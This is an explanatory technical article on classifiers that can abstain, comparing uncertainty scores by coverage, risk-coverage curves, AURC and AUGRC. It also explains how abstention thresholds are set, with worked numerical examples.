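# Comparing uncertainty methods by coverage: abstention on clean, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

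## Classifiers that can abstain, and the inputs they meet

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for a scanned numeral or a species for a photograph of a bird. An ordinary classifier always assigns a label, even when the scan is illegible. Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, lets the program withhold a label. This makes sense where someone else, such as a radiologist or a driver, can take over and where a wrong label does more harm than a missing one.

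A classifier's coverage is the share of inputs it answers instead of abstaining. Some studies compare methods of estimating uncertainty by their coverage, reported separately for ordinary, unusual and tampered inputs. The aim is high coverage on ordinary inputs and low coverage on the other two kinds.

Formally, a selective classifier is a pair (f, g). El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define f as an ordinary classifier and g as a selection function, whose value g(x) is the probability that the program answers input x. Work on neural networks mostly keeps to the values 0 and 1, and builds g from two parts. One is an uncertainty score u(x), a number that is higher when the model is less sure. The other is an abstention threshold t:

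g(x) = 1 if u(x) ≤ t, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

Many papers instead use a confidence score that has to reach a minimum, as Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) do in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. This is the same rule with the sign of the score reversed.

Two quantities describe how the pair performs on a population of inputs. With E for the average over that population, and a loss ℓ that equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one:

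coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

On a finite sample, coverage is the number of answered inputs divided by the total number of inputs, and selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers. Ten invented inputs, sorted by uncertainty, illustrate both.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
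| u(x) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| f(x) | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

With t = 0.25, the program answers inputs 1 to 6, so coverage is 6/10, or 60%. One of the six answers is wrong, so selective risk is 1/6, or about 17%, compared with 30% if the program answered every input. The program also withholds two correct answers (inputs 7 and 9). Lowering t to 0.12 reduces risk to zero and coverage to 40%, while raising it to 0.45 gives 80% coverage and 25% risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as t varies.

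Only the risk calculation needed the bottom row of the table. Coverage can therefore be measured even on inputs whose correct labels are unknown or don't exist.

### Where the reject option came from

Classifiers that can abstain date back to at least the 1950s, when C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation wanted machines to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Worn print and noisy electronics made some characters ambiguous, so his 1957 paper, which Agrawala reprinted in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), gave the machine one channel for each character and an extra one for rejection. Chow proved that the machine makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate if it computes the probability of each character given the signal, names the most probable one if its probability reaches a constant β, and rejects the signal otherwise. In *On optimum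 recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he derived a general relation between the error and reject probabilities of such a system.

In the notation above, Chow's rule answers when u(x) ≤ t, where u(x) is the true probability of error. The rule assumes that the statistics of signal and noise are known, but a neural network has only estimates of them, which may be poor where they matter. Chow's error rate also differs from selective risk because it divides the number of wrong answers by all inputs, not only the answered ones. In the ten-input example at t = 0.25, the error rate is 10% and the selective risk is 17%.

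El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped the assumption of known statistics and asked what a learner can guarantee from m training examples if some classifier in the family is perfect. A learner can achieve zero risk by refusing every input, so coverage matters too. Their learner answers only when every classifier in the family that fits the training data gives the same label. For a finite family, the guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as m grows, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/m. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero risk must refuse every input.

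Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the scheme to deep networks, choosing only the threshold and leaving the trained network unchanged. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method guaranteed an error of 2% with probability 99.9% while the network answered almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. Their *SelectiveNet* (2019) trains the classifier and its rule for abstaining together, for a coverage that the user fixes in advance.

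### The uncertainty scores

The rule depends on u(x), for which there are many candidates. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) distinguish the method that produces a predictive distribution, such as five separately trained networks, from the measure that reduces it to a number, such as entropy. This distinction helps in reading comparisons because a study that ranks "methods" by coverage usually ranks combinations of a method and a measure, each with a threshold.

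Four scores come up constantly.

- **Maximum softmax probability.** The last layer of a typical classifier, the softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1. The largest of them serves as confidence, and 1 minus the largest as uncertainty.
- **Predictive entropy.** This is −Σ pₖ log pₖ over the K classes, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes tie. Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, divide it by log K so that it runs from 0 to 1.
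- **Disagreement within an ensemble.** Several networks classify the same input, or one network does so repeatedly with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), and the spread of their outputs is the uncertainty.
- **Dirichlet strength.** An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each class instead of a probability. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, add 1 to each amount, sum the results to get the strength S, and take K/S as the uncertainty.

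Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that softmax outputs need not be true probabilities. The abstention rule uses only their order, so a score that ranks errors as more uncertain than correct answers is good enough, whatever its values.

The scores differ in whether they compute entropy before or after averaging the networks' predictions. Suppose that one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, while a second gives the reverse. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Two networks that both give each class 0.5 have the same average. Subtracting the mean of the individual networks' entropies leaves 0.71 bits for the pair that disagrees and 0 for the pair that gives even splits. Researchers often interpret uncertainty from disagreement as epistemic, meaning that more training data could reduce it, and uncertainty the networks share as aleatoric, meaning that it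 comes from noise in the data. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that this division is a modelling convention and shifts with the choice of model.

The uncertainty K/S, where K is the number of classes and S the Dirichlet strength, depends on the total evidence but not on how it is distributed among the classes. In the worked example by Sensoy and colleagues, a ten-class network with no evidence has S = 10 and an uncertainty of 1. With 40 units of evidence for one class, S rises to 50 and the uncertainty falls to 0.2. Spreading the same 40 units evenly, four to a class, leaves both values unchanged, even though every class now has an expected probability of 0.1 and the entropy is at its maximum. A classifier that abstains above a threshold of 0.5 would therefore answer on this input if it used K/S, but abstain if it used normalised entropy.

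Zhou and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that ensembles may owe their advantage to better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. An ensemble replaces both the classifier f and the uncertainty score u, so a lower selective risk does not by itself show that the score is better.

### Shifted and attacked inputs

Chow's characters all came from one printing process. Deployed classifiers also receive inputs from other sources, and papers tend to call all of these "out-of-distribution" (OOD), a term that covers two different situations.

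Under covariate shift the inputs look different but still belong to the known classes. Kumar and colleagues add simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur to ordinary photographs; a truck in fog is still a truck, and "truck" is still the correct answer. Sensoy and colleagues rotate a handwritten 1. A standard softmax network reads it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability each time. The uncertainty of their evidential network climbs after about 50 degrees. It is a single digit, picked for illustration, but it does show a correct answer that exists and that the softmax network confidently misses. (Not every alteration preserves the label. Turn a 6 upside down and it is a 9.)

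Under semantic shift, a classifier receives inputs that belong to none of its known classes. Sensoy and colleagues ask what a digit classifier should do with a picture of a cat. All ten of its labels are wrong, so any answer is an error, and its selective risk on cat pictures is 100% at any coverage above zero.

Researchers also grade out-of-distribution data by its distance from the training data. For the digit classifier, a handwritten letter B is near because it has the same pen strokes on the same plain background and looks much like an 8. The photograph of a cat is far. No sharp line separates the two, and in practice benchmark designers decide which datasets count as near or far.

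To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts from an input x that the classifier labels correctly and searches for an altered input x′ that it labels wrongly, under a limit on the size of the change. The limit is usually stated as a norm, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. With the maximum norm, ε caps the change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, an attacker may brighten or darken each pixel of a cat photograph by up to 8 steps, which a viewer would hardly notice, to try to make the network output "dog". With the Euclidean norm, ε caps the total change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. The correct label stays the same, as it does in fog, but an attacker can use the network to find the worst change available, and can target the uncertainty score as well as the label.

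The comparisons report coverage for each of these three populations: clean coverage on unaltered inputs from the training distribution, shifted coverage on inputs from another distribution, and adversarial coverage on inputs altered by an attack within a set limit. Adversarial coverage means little unless both the attack and the limit are stated.

### Two meanings of coverage

"Coverage" has another meaning in statistics. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels (or an interval, for a numerical quantity), and its coverage is the share of inputs whose true answer lies in that set or interval.

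*Beyond Confidence* uses a typical construction. It computes −log p for each input in a held-out calibration set with known labels, where p is the network's probability for the true label. With 99 calibration inputs and a target coverage of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose −log p does not exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 2.3, the set includes every label with a probability of at least about 0.10, so an input with label probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 receives a set of two labels. For new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration data, the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%.

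A conformal predictor never has to abstain. One that always returns the full list of labels has perfect conformal coverage but is useless. A selective classifier that answers every input has 100% coverage, even if every answer is wrong.

Kumar and colleagues use conformal prediction sets and abstention together, with a separate threshold for each. As the simulated weather worsened, the abstention rate rose from 13.5% to 63.4%, while they report that conformal coverage stayed above 90%. Selective coverage, the share of inputs answered, therefore fell from 86.5% to 36.6%, more than fifty points below the conformal coverage. The conformal guarantee does not extend to shifted inputs, and for LiDAR, a 3D laser sensor, they claim only that coverage stayed above 84.5%.

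From here on, coverage means the share of inputs answered. It depends on the classifier, the score, the threshold and the population of inputs. If the program from the ten-input example, still at t = 0.25, answers three of ten foggy photographs, its shifted coverage is 30%. Halving the threshold can only lower that figure or leave it unchanged, but it doesn't make the network any better at recognising fog. Refusing every input would reduce shifted coverage to zero, the best possible result if the aim is to keep it low. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the three answers were right.

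## Error against coverage on a single population

On a single population of inputs with known labels, each abstention threshold gives a classifier one coverage and one selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots these pairs for all thresholds.

To draw it, sort the predictions from most to least confident and raise the threshold so that the program answers one more input at a time, noting coverage and selective risk at each step. Suppose that a classifier gets two of ten inputs wrong, and that three uncertainty scores rank its predictions differently. Method A puts the errors 9th and 10th in confidence, method B puts them 1st and 10th, and method C puts them 5th and 6th. Their selective risks are:

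| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

All three curves end at 0.20, the classifier's overall error rate, because the order stops mattering once the program answers everything. At the left end, the risk depends on a single prediction. Method B's most confident answer is wrong, so its curve starts at 1.00 and falls only as correct answers are added. The curves of B and C cross, so the threshold determines which has the lower risk.

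Method A ranks perfectly, with every correct prediction ahead of every error. Its risk is zero until coverage reaches the classifier's accuracy, acc, when the correct predictions run out. At any higher coverage c, the risk is 1 − acc/c. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, that is 1 − 0.8/0.9 = 0.11 at 90% coverage. Getting below this curve requires changing the classifier. Real scores stay above it, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) investigates what causes the gap.

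Several inputs can have the same score. No threshold can separate them, so a curve that adds inputs one at a time depends on an arbitrary order. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. If all ten inputs above had the same score, the curve would be flat at 0.20.

### Areas under the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the curve's average height. On a sample of n inputs, with Rₖ for the selective risk after k answers:

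AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The AURC is 0.031 for method A, 0.303 for B and 0.149 for C, and lower is better. At every coverage, a random ranking's expected risk equals the overall error rate, so its expected AURC here is 0.20.

Even method A's AURC is above zero, because the classifier gets two inputs wrong and the program eventually has to answer them. Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same predictions, which leaves 0 for A, 0.272 for B and 0.118 for C. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, then divide the excess by the difference between the error rate and the perfect-ranking AURC. On their scale, 0 is perfect and a random ranking averages 1. Method B gets 1.61 and method C 0.70. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses essentially the same scale for programs that identify molecules from mass spectra, because a model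 with many errors has a high AURC even if its score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

The error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on how many errors there are. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting as half. Two errors and eight correct predictions make 16 pairs. Method A gives the error the higher score in all 16, so its AUROC is 1. In method B, the error in 1st place has a lower score than all eight correct predictions and the error in 10th place has a higher score than all eight, so the AUROC is 8/16, or 0.5. In method C, each error has a higher score than four of the correct predictions, which also gives 8/16.

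Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, start from a different risk. Selective risk is the chance that an answer is wrong, given that the program has answered. A patient who already has the program's diagnosis wants to know this number. Someone who is comparing programs before any patient arrives may care more about the chance that the program both answers and gets it wrong, which Traub and colleagues call the generalized risk. It divides the errors by all inputs, as Chow's error rate did. The area under its curve is AUGRC:

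AUGRC = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n, where Gₖ = (errors among the first k answers) / n

For method A, the generalized risk is 0.1 after nine answers and 0.2 after ten, so AUGRC is 0.3/10, or 0.03. For method B, the risk is 0.1 nine times and 0.2 once, and for method C it is 0.1 once and 0.2 five times. The risks add up to 1.1 for each of these two methods, so both have an AUGRC of 0.11.

| Method | Places of the errors | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
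|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9th, 10th | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.03 |
| B | 1st, 10th | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
| C | 5th, 6th | 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.11 |

B and C tie on AUROC and AUGRC, yet B's AURC is twice as high. The reason is that each area is a weighted count of errors, with different weights. *UtilityBench* (2026) writes the AURC weight of an error in place j as

(1/n) · (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n)

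because the error raises the selective risk by 1/k at every k from j onwards. The corresponding AUGRC weight is (n − j + 1)/n², which shrinks by the same amount with each place. With ten inputs, an error in last place adds 0.010 to either area. An error in 1st place adds 0.100 to AUGRC but 0.293 to AURC, so B's most confident error accounts for nearly all of its AURC of 0.303.

### What AUGRC is made of

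Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC depends on only two numbers, the classifier's accuracy and its error-detection AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

One can derive the formula by drawing two inputs at random, x and z, and setting the threshold at the program's confidence on z. AUGRC is then the probability that the program answers x and gets it wrong, which requires x to be an error made with at least as much confidence as the prediction on z. The probability that x is an error and z is correct is (1 − acc) · acc, and in that case the program is more confident on x with probability 1 − AUROC. The product is the first term, which a better ranking would reduce. The probability that both are errors is (1 − acc)², and in that case the program is more confident on x half the time. The product is the second term, which no ranking can reduce because reordering the errors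 among themselves still leaves x ahead half the time.

(Traub and colleagues describe the sum as the probability that two random inputs are both errors, or that one is an error and has higher confidence than the other, correct one. That probability is actually twice AUGRC, since either input could be the error.)

With acc = 0.8, the formula becomes 0.16 · (1 − AUROC) + 0.02, which gives 0.02 for method A and 0.10 for B and C. Each value is 0.01 less than the sum gave because the two calculations fill in the curve between points differently. Each error raises the generalized risk by 1/n over a step of width 1/n. The sum counts the full rise across that step, while the formula assumes a straight line and counts half of it. The sum is therefore larger by 1/(2n²) per error, or by the error rate divided by 2n in total, which here is 0.2/20 = 0.01. With 10,000 inputs the gap would be 0.00001. The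 gap is the same for any two scores on one classifier, so it cancels out, but Kuboyama (2026) points out in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that it can change a comparison. This can happen when two classifiers have different error rates and nearly equal areas.

AURC has a similar gap. The area under the smooth perfect-ranking curve is 1 − acc + acc · ln(acc), which is 0.021 at 80% accuracy, while method A's ten points give 0.031.

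### How much a confident error should count

Traub and colleagues propose five requirements for a metric that sums up all thresholds:

1. It responds both to the classifier's accuracy and to how well the score ranks errors.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. It judges a ranking by how many swaps separate it from a perfect one, as AUROC does.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one that does not come from the classifier's own output.
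5. It works with other measures of error than right or wrong, such as the overlap between a predicted and a true tumour outline.

By their assessment, AUGRC meets all five. AUROC fails the first, second and fifth because it ignores accuracy and needs a yes-or-no error. AURC fails the second and third. They illustrate this with three invented rankings of 20 predictions. One method has lower accuracy and AUROC than another but a better AURC, because the other method makes one very confident error.

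The second failure depends on the third requirement. Correcting an error always lowers AURC, and so does moving an error one place down the ranking, so in that sense AURC improves whenever the method does. It breaks the second requirement only if AUROC is the measure of ranking quality. If the two errors in the ten-input example are ranked 4th and 6th, AUROC drops to 0.44, below method B's 0.5, while AURC is 0.174, far better than B's 0.303. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether one considers a single error at the very top worse than two in the middle.

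Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by AURC and by AUGRC, using 500 random resamplings of each test set to guard against chance. Switching metrics changed the top three on five of the six datasets. In the rankings on the original test sets, however, the scores that led by AURC also led by AUGRC on all six.

Some of the change in rank between AURC and AUGRC comes from tuning. One of the 13 scores is the predictive entropy of a network trained with DeepGamblers, a method that gives the network an extra output for abstaining. On the BREEDS dataset, this score ranks seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC if the training settings are tuned separately for each metric. If the settings tuned for AUGRC are used for both, it ranks first by AURC and second by AUGRC.

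Other rankings differ between AURC and AUGRC even under identical settings. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the DeepGamblers abstention output ranks eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC. Traub and colleagues compare it with predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, which has a better AURC despite lower accuracy and lower AUROC. Four of the DeepGamblers network's 446 test errors produce the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve, up to about 27% coverage. The researchers found that the images behind both methods' most confident errors were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A wrong label makes a confident correct answer count as a confident error, the kind AURC weights most heavily.

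The heavy weight that AURC gives to confident errors can also be justified, because abstention is least able to catch these errors. They remain among the answers until the threshold is very strict. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses excess AURC as its main metric for this reason. The choice made little difference in its data, where the rankings by AUGRC and excess AURC had a rank correlation of 0.91. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, make a similar argument for training a model to reduce its AURC.

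The choice between AURC and AUGRC depends largely on how often the program will abstain. Three quarters of method B's AURC comes from thresholds at which the program answers half of its inputs or fewer, and a program meant to answer 90% would never use those thresholds. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only part of the coverage range when some coverages are irrelevant. AURC is easier to defend when the program answers only the inputs it is most confident about and someone has checked the test labels. For noisy labels and high coverage, AUGRC is the safer choice.

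The weights also affect how well a test set can measure either area. Zhou and colleagues express AURC as an average of weighted losses and derive the weight −ln(1 − G) for a large population, where G is the share of inputs with equal or lower confidence. The average weight is 1. A prediction of median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile 4.6, and one at the 99.9th 6.9. The weight has no upper limit, whereas AUGRC weights scaled to the same average never exceed 2.

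From a test set we know only a prediction's rank within the sample, so the weight has to be estimated. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate is biased and tends to be too low for the most confident predictions, where its error is also largest. With 100 test inputs, they approximate the expected squared error as about 50 times as large at the 99th percentile as at the median. The estimated AURC still converges on the true AURC as the sample size n grows, with an error of order √(ln n / n). In their experiments on image and text datasets, its average error shrank steadily as the samples grew from 8 to 1,024 inputs. SELE, an estimate that Franc and colleagues had proposed as a lower bound on AURC, stayed well below the true value.

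This is a reason for caution with small medical datasets. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which uses 917 images, reports AURC separately for each train-test split so that readers can see how much it varies.

Unlike coverage, both areas require labels, often many. Two scores on the same classifier share its predictions, so their accuracy is known to be equal without any labels. Their AUGRC can still differ because they rank the same errors differently, and labels are needed to tell which is lower. In ten comparisons with pretrained image classifiers, Kuboyama found that picking the score with the lowest AUGRC took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%.

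Neither AURC nor AUGRC accounts for how serious an error is. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC, even if one system's errors are far more serious. The proof covers any metric that uses only the order of right and wrong predictions, so it also applies to AUGRC. For example, a program that confidently mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue gets the same area as one that makes the opposite mistake at the same rank.

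### Accuracy inside the areas

The best-known argument for AURC, which predates AUGRC, is that it improves on AUROC. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10, then marked m of its least confident correct predictions as wrong and left the confidence scores unchanged. The altered version is never more accurate than the original at any threshold, so its score on a sensible metric should get worse as m grows.

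| Correct predictions turned into errors | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 0.605 |

AUROC improves each time because the new errors all have low confidence, which makes them easy to tell apart from the remaining correct predictions. A researcher who judged methods by AUROC alone could therefore improve a result by making the classifier worse on hard inputs. AURC, for which lower is better, rises each time because the classifier makes more errors.

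Ding and colleagues add that excess AURC has the same problem as AUROC. With their numbers, subtracting the area under the perfect-ranking curve at each accuracy leaves 0.33% for the original network and 0.29% to 0.32% for the damaged ones, so the original ranks last. Cattelan and Silva's scale divides that excess by a quantity that grows with the error rate, so it also favours the damaged networks.

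The experiment does not favour AURC over AUGRC, because both are sums of positive weights over the errors, so turning a correct prediction into an error without changing the order must raise both. It also does not conflict with the objection by Traub and colleagues, which is about how AURC distributes its weight. According to both papers, a metric for comparing whole systems has to include accuracy.

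Because AUGRC includes accuracy, a more accurate classifier can get a better score despite ranking its errors worse. A classifier with 95% accuracy and an error-detection AUROC of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.0084, while one with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95 has an AUGRC of 0.0095. The first has the better, lower AUGRC even though its uncertainty score is much worse at picking out errors. In an extreme case, a classifier that is right 99% of the time and draws its uncertainty scores at random has an expected AUGRC of 0.005, the same as a classifier that is right 90% of the time and ranks its errors perfectly.

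Classifiers with different accuracies can also have the same AURC, though the numbers differ slightly. The perfectly ranked classifier with 90% accuracy has an AURC of 0.0052. A classifier with random scores has an expected AURC equal to its error rate, so it needs an accuracy of about 99.5% to match that. Higher accuracy helps in both cases because fewer errors enter the sum, wherever the score would have ranked them.

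In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) retrained one network architecture on ImageNet with 18 uncertainty methods, including the evidential method of Sensoy and colleagues and the related PostNet. Most methods came within 0.014 of an ordinary network's error-detection AUROC, but the two evidential methods did considerably better. They had no such lead in the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage (1 minus AURC for right-or-wrong errors), because they classify less accurately. Their AUROC advantage also disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy from all the methods.

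Accuracy can be part of the result or a confounder, depending on the question. Traub and colleagues want it in the metric because choosing an uncertainty score often means choosing a different classifier as well, as with dropout and ensembles. Someone buying a complete system has no reason to separate accuracy from the quality of the uncertainty estimates. But a lower area under the curve is not enough to show that one method estimates uncertainty better. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), which reports substantially lower AURC from pairing networks with as little as 10% extra computation, acknowledges that the metric mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

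The cleanest comparison applies several scores to one trained network, so that accuracy is identical. The metrics then largely agree. Ding and colleagues prove that, at equal accuracy, one method's risk-coverage curve is at least as good as another's everywhere exactly when the same is true of their ROC curves. If the curves cross, AURC and AUROC can still disagree, as methods B and C showed. AUGRC and AUROC always rank the methods the same way, because the formula makes AUGRC a linear function of AUROC at fixed accuracy. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which compares two confidence scores from a single rare-disease model, found the formula accurate to within 0.00001 on its own runs. It therefore reports AUROC and does not count AUGRC as separate support for its conclusions.

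## How the abstention threshold is set

AURC and AUGRC average over every threshold, but a program in use needs just one. The five main ways to choose it are to fix the share of clean inputs that the program answers, cap the error rate among its answers, weigh the harm of an error against the harm of abstaining, separate clean inputs from a sample of out-of-distribution ones, or pick the threshold that works best on the test data.

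### Fixing clean coverage

The simplest rule needs only unlabeled clean inputs that the network did not train on. For the network to answer 95% of clean inputs, the threshold is the 950th lowest uncertainty score among 1,000 of them. Papers on out-of-distribution detection use this rule when they report a false-positive rate at 95%. The rule does not control how many of the answers are wrong.

The 950th score depends on which 1,000 inputs are in the sample. If no two scores are equal, the true coverage at the k-th smallest of n scores follows a beta distribution, whatever the classifier or score:

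mean = k / (n + 1)

variance = k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))

When the threshold is the 950th of 1,000 scores, true coverage has a mean of 94.9% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so it usually lies between about 93.5% and 96.3%. The standard deviation is 2.3 points with 100 inputs and 0.2 points with 10,000. Using the 962nd of 1,000 scores instead gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of clean inputs will be answered.

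This error also affects shifted coverage, sometimes much more than clean coverage. When the threshold moves slightly, each population's coverage changes in proportion to the share of its scores near the threshold. If that share is five times as large for shifted inputs as for clean ones, a standard deviation of 0.7 points in clean coverage becomes 3.5 points in shifted coverage. A three-point difference between two methods could then be due to chance in the calibration sample.

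The quantile rule sets a separate threshold for each method because the methods measure uncertainty on different scales. Suppose a ten-class network gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly. The uncertainty is 0.10 by maximum softmax probability and 0.24 by normalised entropy. An evidential network with the same expected probabilities has an uncertainty K/S of 0.11. With a single threshold of 0.2, the program would abstain with entropy but answer with the other two. Distances in a network's internal representation have no upper limit, so with the same threshold the program might abstain on every input.

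The scale of even a single score can change. Dividing the raw outputs of a two-class network by 2 lowers a top probability of 0.95 to 0.81 without changing how its predictions rank by confidence. A program that requires a top probability of at least 0.9 would then abstain on that input.

### Capping the error rate

Selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv, searches for the largest coverage that keeps selective risk under a target r\* with probability at least 1 − δ. It works with any trained classifier and any confidence score, but it needs m labelled inputs drawn independently from the distribution on which the classifier will be used.

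1. Sort the m inputs by confidence and let k be log₂ m, rounded up. This is the number of thresholds to try.
2. Use the confidence of the middle input as the threshold. Count the inputs that the program would answer, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk by solving Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer if each answer is wrong with probability b.
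4. If b is below r\*, move the threshold halfway towards answering everything that is still in the search range. Otherwise, move it halfway towards answering nothing. Repeat from step 2 until k thresholds have had their turn.
5. Return the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing δ by k accounts for the repeated attempts. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The last threshold may still miss the target, so the user should compare the returned bound with r\*.

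With 5,000 labelled inputs and δ = 0.001, k is 13, and the bound needs at least 469 answers to certify a risk below 2%, even if all of them are correct.

On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images to set the threshold for a 1% target risk. The classifier answered 78.6% of a similar number of held-out images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. Held-out risk stayed below the target in every experiment they tabulated. However, their printed bounds are tighter than the equation gives. At the 1% threshold, the classifier answered about 3,911 calibration images with 31 errors, for which the equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the printed 0.99%. By the same calculation, the 2% guarantee on ImageNet should be about 2.3%. Applying the equation as written should therefore give lower coverage than these tables report.

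The proof also has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, while after the first step the search picks thresholds using errors it has already counted on the same inputs. Newer procedures avoid this. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decisions by language models, proposes candidate thresholds on one half of the calibration data and tests them on the other half, from strictest to most permissive. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests candidates in a fixed order and stops at the first failure.

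Priye and colleagues calculate how often such a test can succeed. If the true selective risk is 5% and the target is 10%, 179 answered examples give an 80% chance of a certificate at 95% confidence. Certifying 50 groups of inputs at once, such as patient subgroups, takes 450 examples per group. If the true risk is 9%, only one point below the target, each group needs 13,407 examples.

These guarantees can fail even when the distribution stays the same. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, studied a language model that extracts fields such as prices from receipts. He used a simpler rule, which aims to keep risk at the target on average instead of with high probability, and found three problems:

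- **Reusing data.** When he fitted a flexible confidence score and its threshold on the same fields, a 10% target produced a 12.7% risk, and the risk exceeded the target in 95% of 40 random splits. Fitting the score and the threshold on separate halves reduced the risk to 9.2% and coverage from 41.6% to 26.6%.
- **Dependent inputs.** Errors cluster within receipts, so a sample of fields carried only about as much information as half that number of independent ones.
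- **Tied scores.** When a missing signal left the score with few distinct values, many fields tied, and the smallest group that a candidate threshold could accept already had a risk of 11.4%, so no certificate at 10% was possible.

### Coverage at a target risk

Once each method has a threshold for the same target risk, the methods can be compared by coverage, and higher is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* reports coverage at a target risk for programs that identify molecules from mass spectra. The researchers split 17,556 test spectra into two halves, ran SGR on one half with δ = 0.001, and measured coverage and risk on the other. Each program ranks candidate molecules, and an answer counts as correct if the true molecule is among the top 1, 5 or 20. The coverages for an ensemble of five transformer networks are below, with the measured risk in brackets.

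| Target risk | First candidate | First 5 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no threshold found | 7.7% (6.8%) | 15.5% (6.7%) |
| 20% | 5.1% (13.1%) | 15.0% (17.0%) | 42.5% (17.4%) |
| 30% | 8.7% (24.5%) | 28.1% (26.2%) | 64.9% (28.0%) |
| 50% | 18.3% (47.6%) | 55.8% (47.1%) | 99.97% (42.8%) |

The 99.97% coverage is weak evidence of the uncertainty score's quality, because the ensemble places the true molecule among its first 20 candidates for 57% of the spectra and so meets a 50% target without abstaining. An ensemble of simpler networks, which places the true molecule in its first 20 for 48% of the spectra, reached at most 87% coverage at the same target. Coverage at a target risk therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks its predictions, as AUGRC does.

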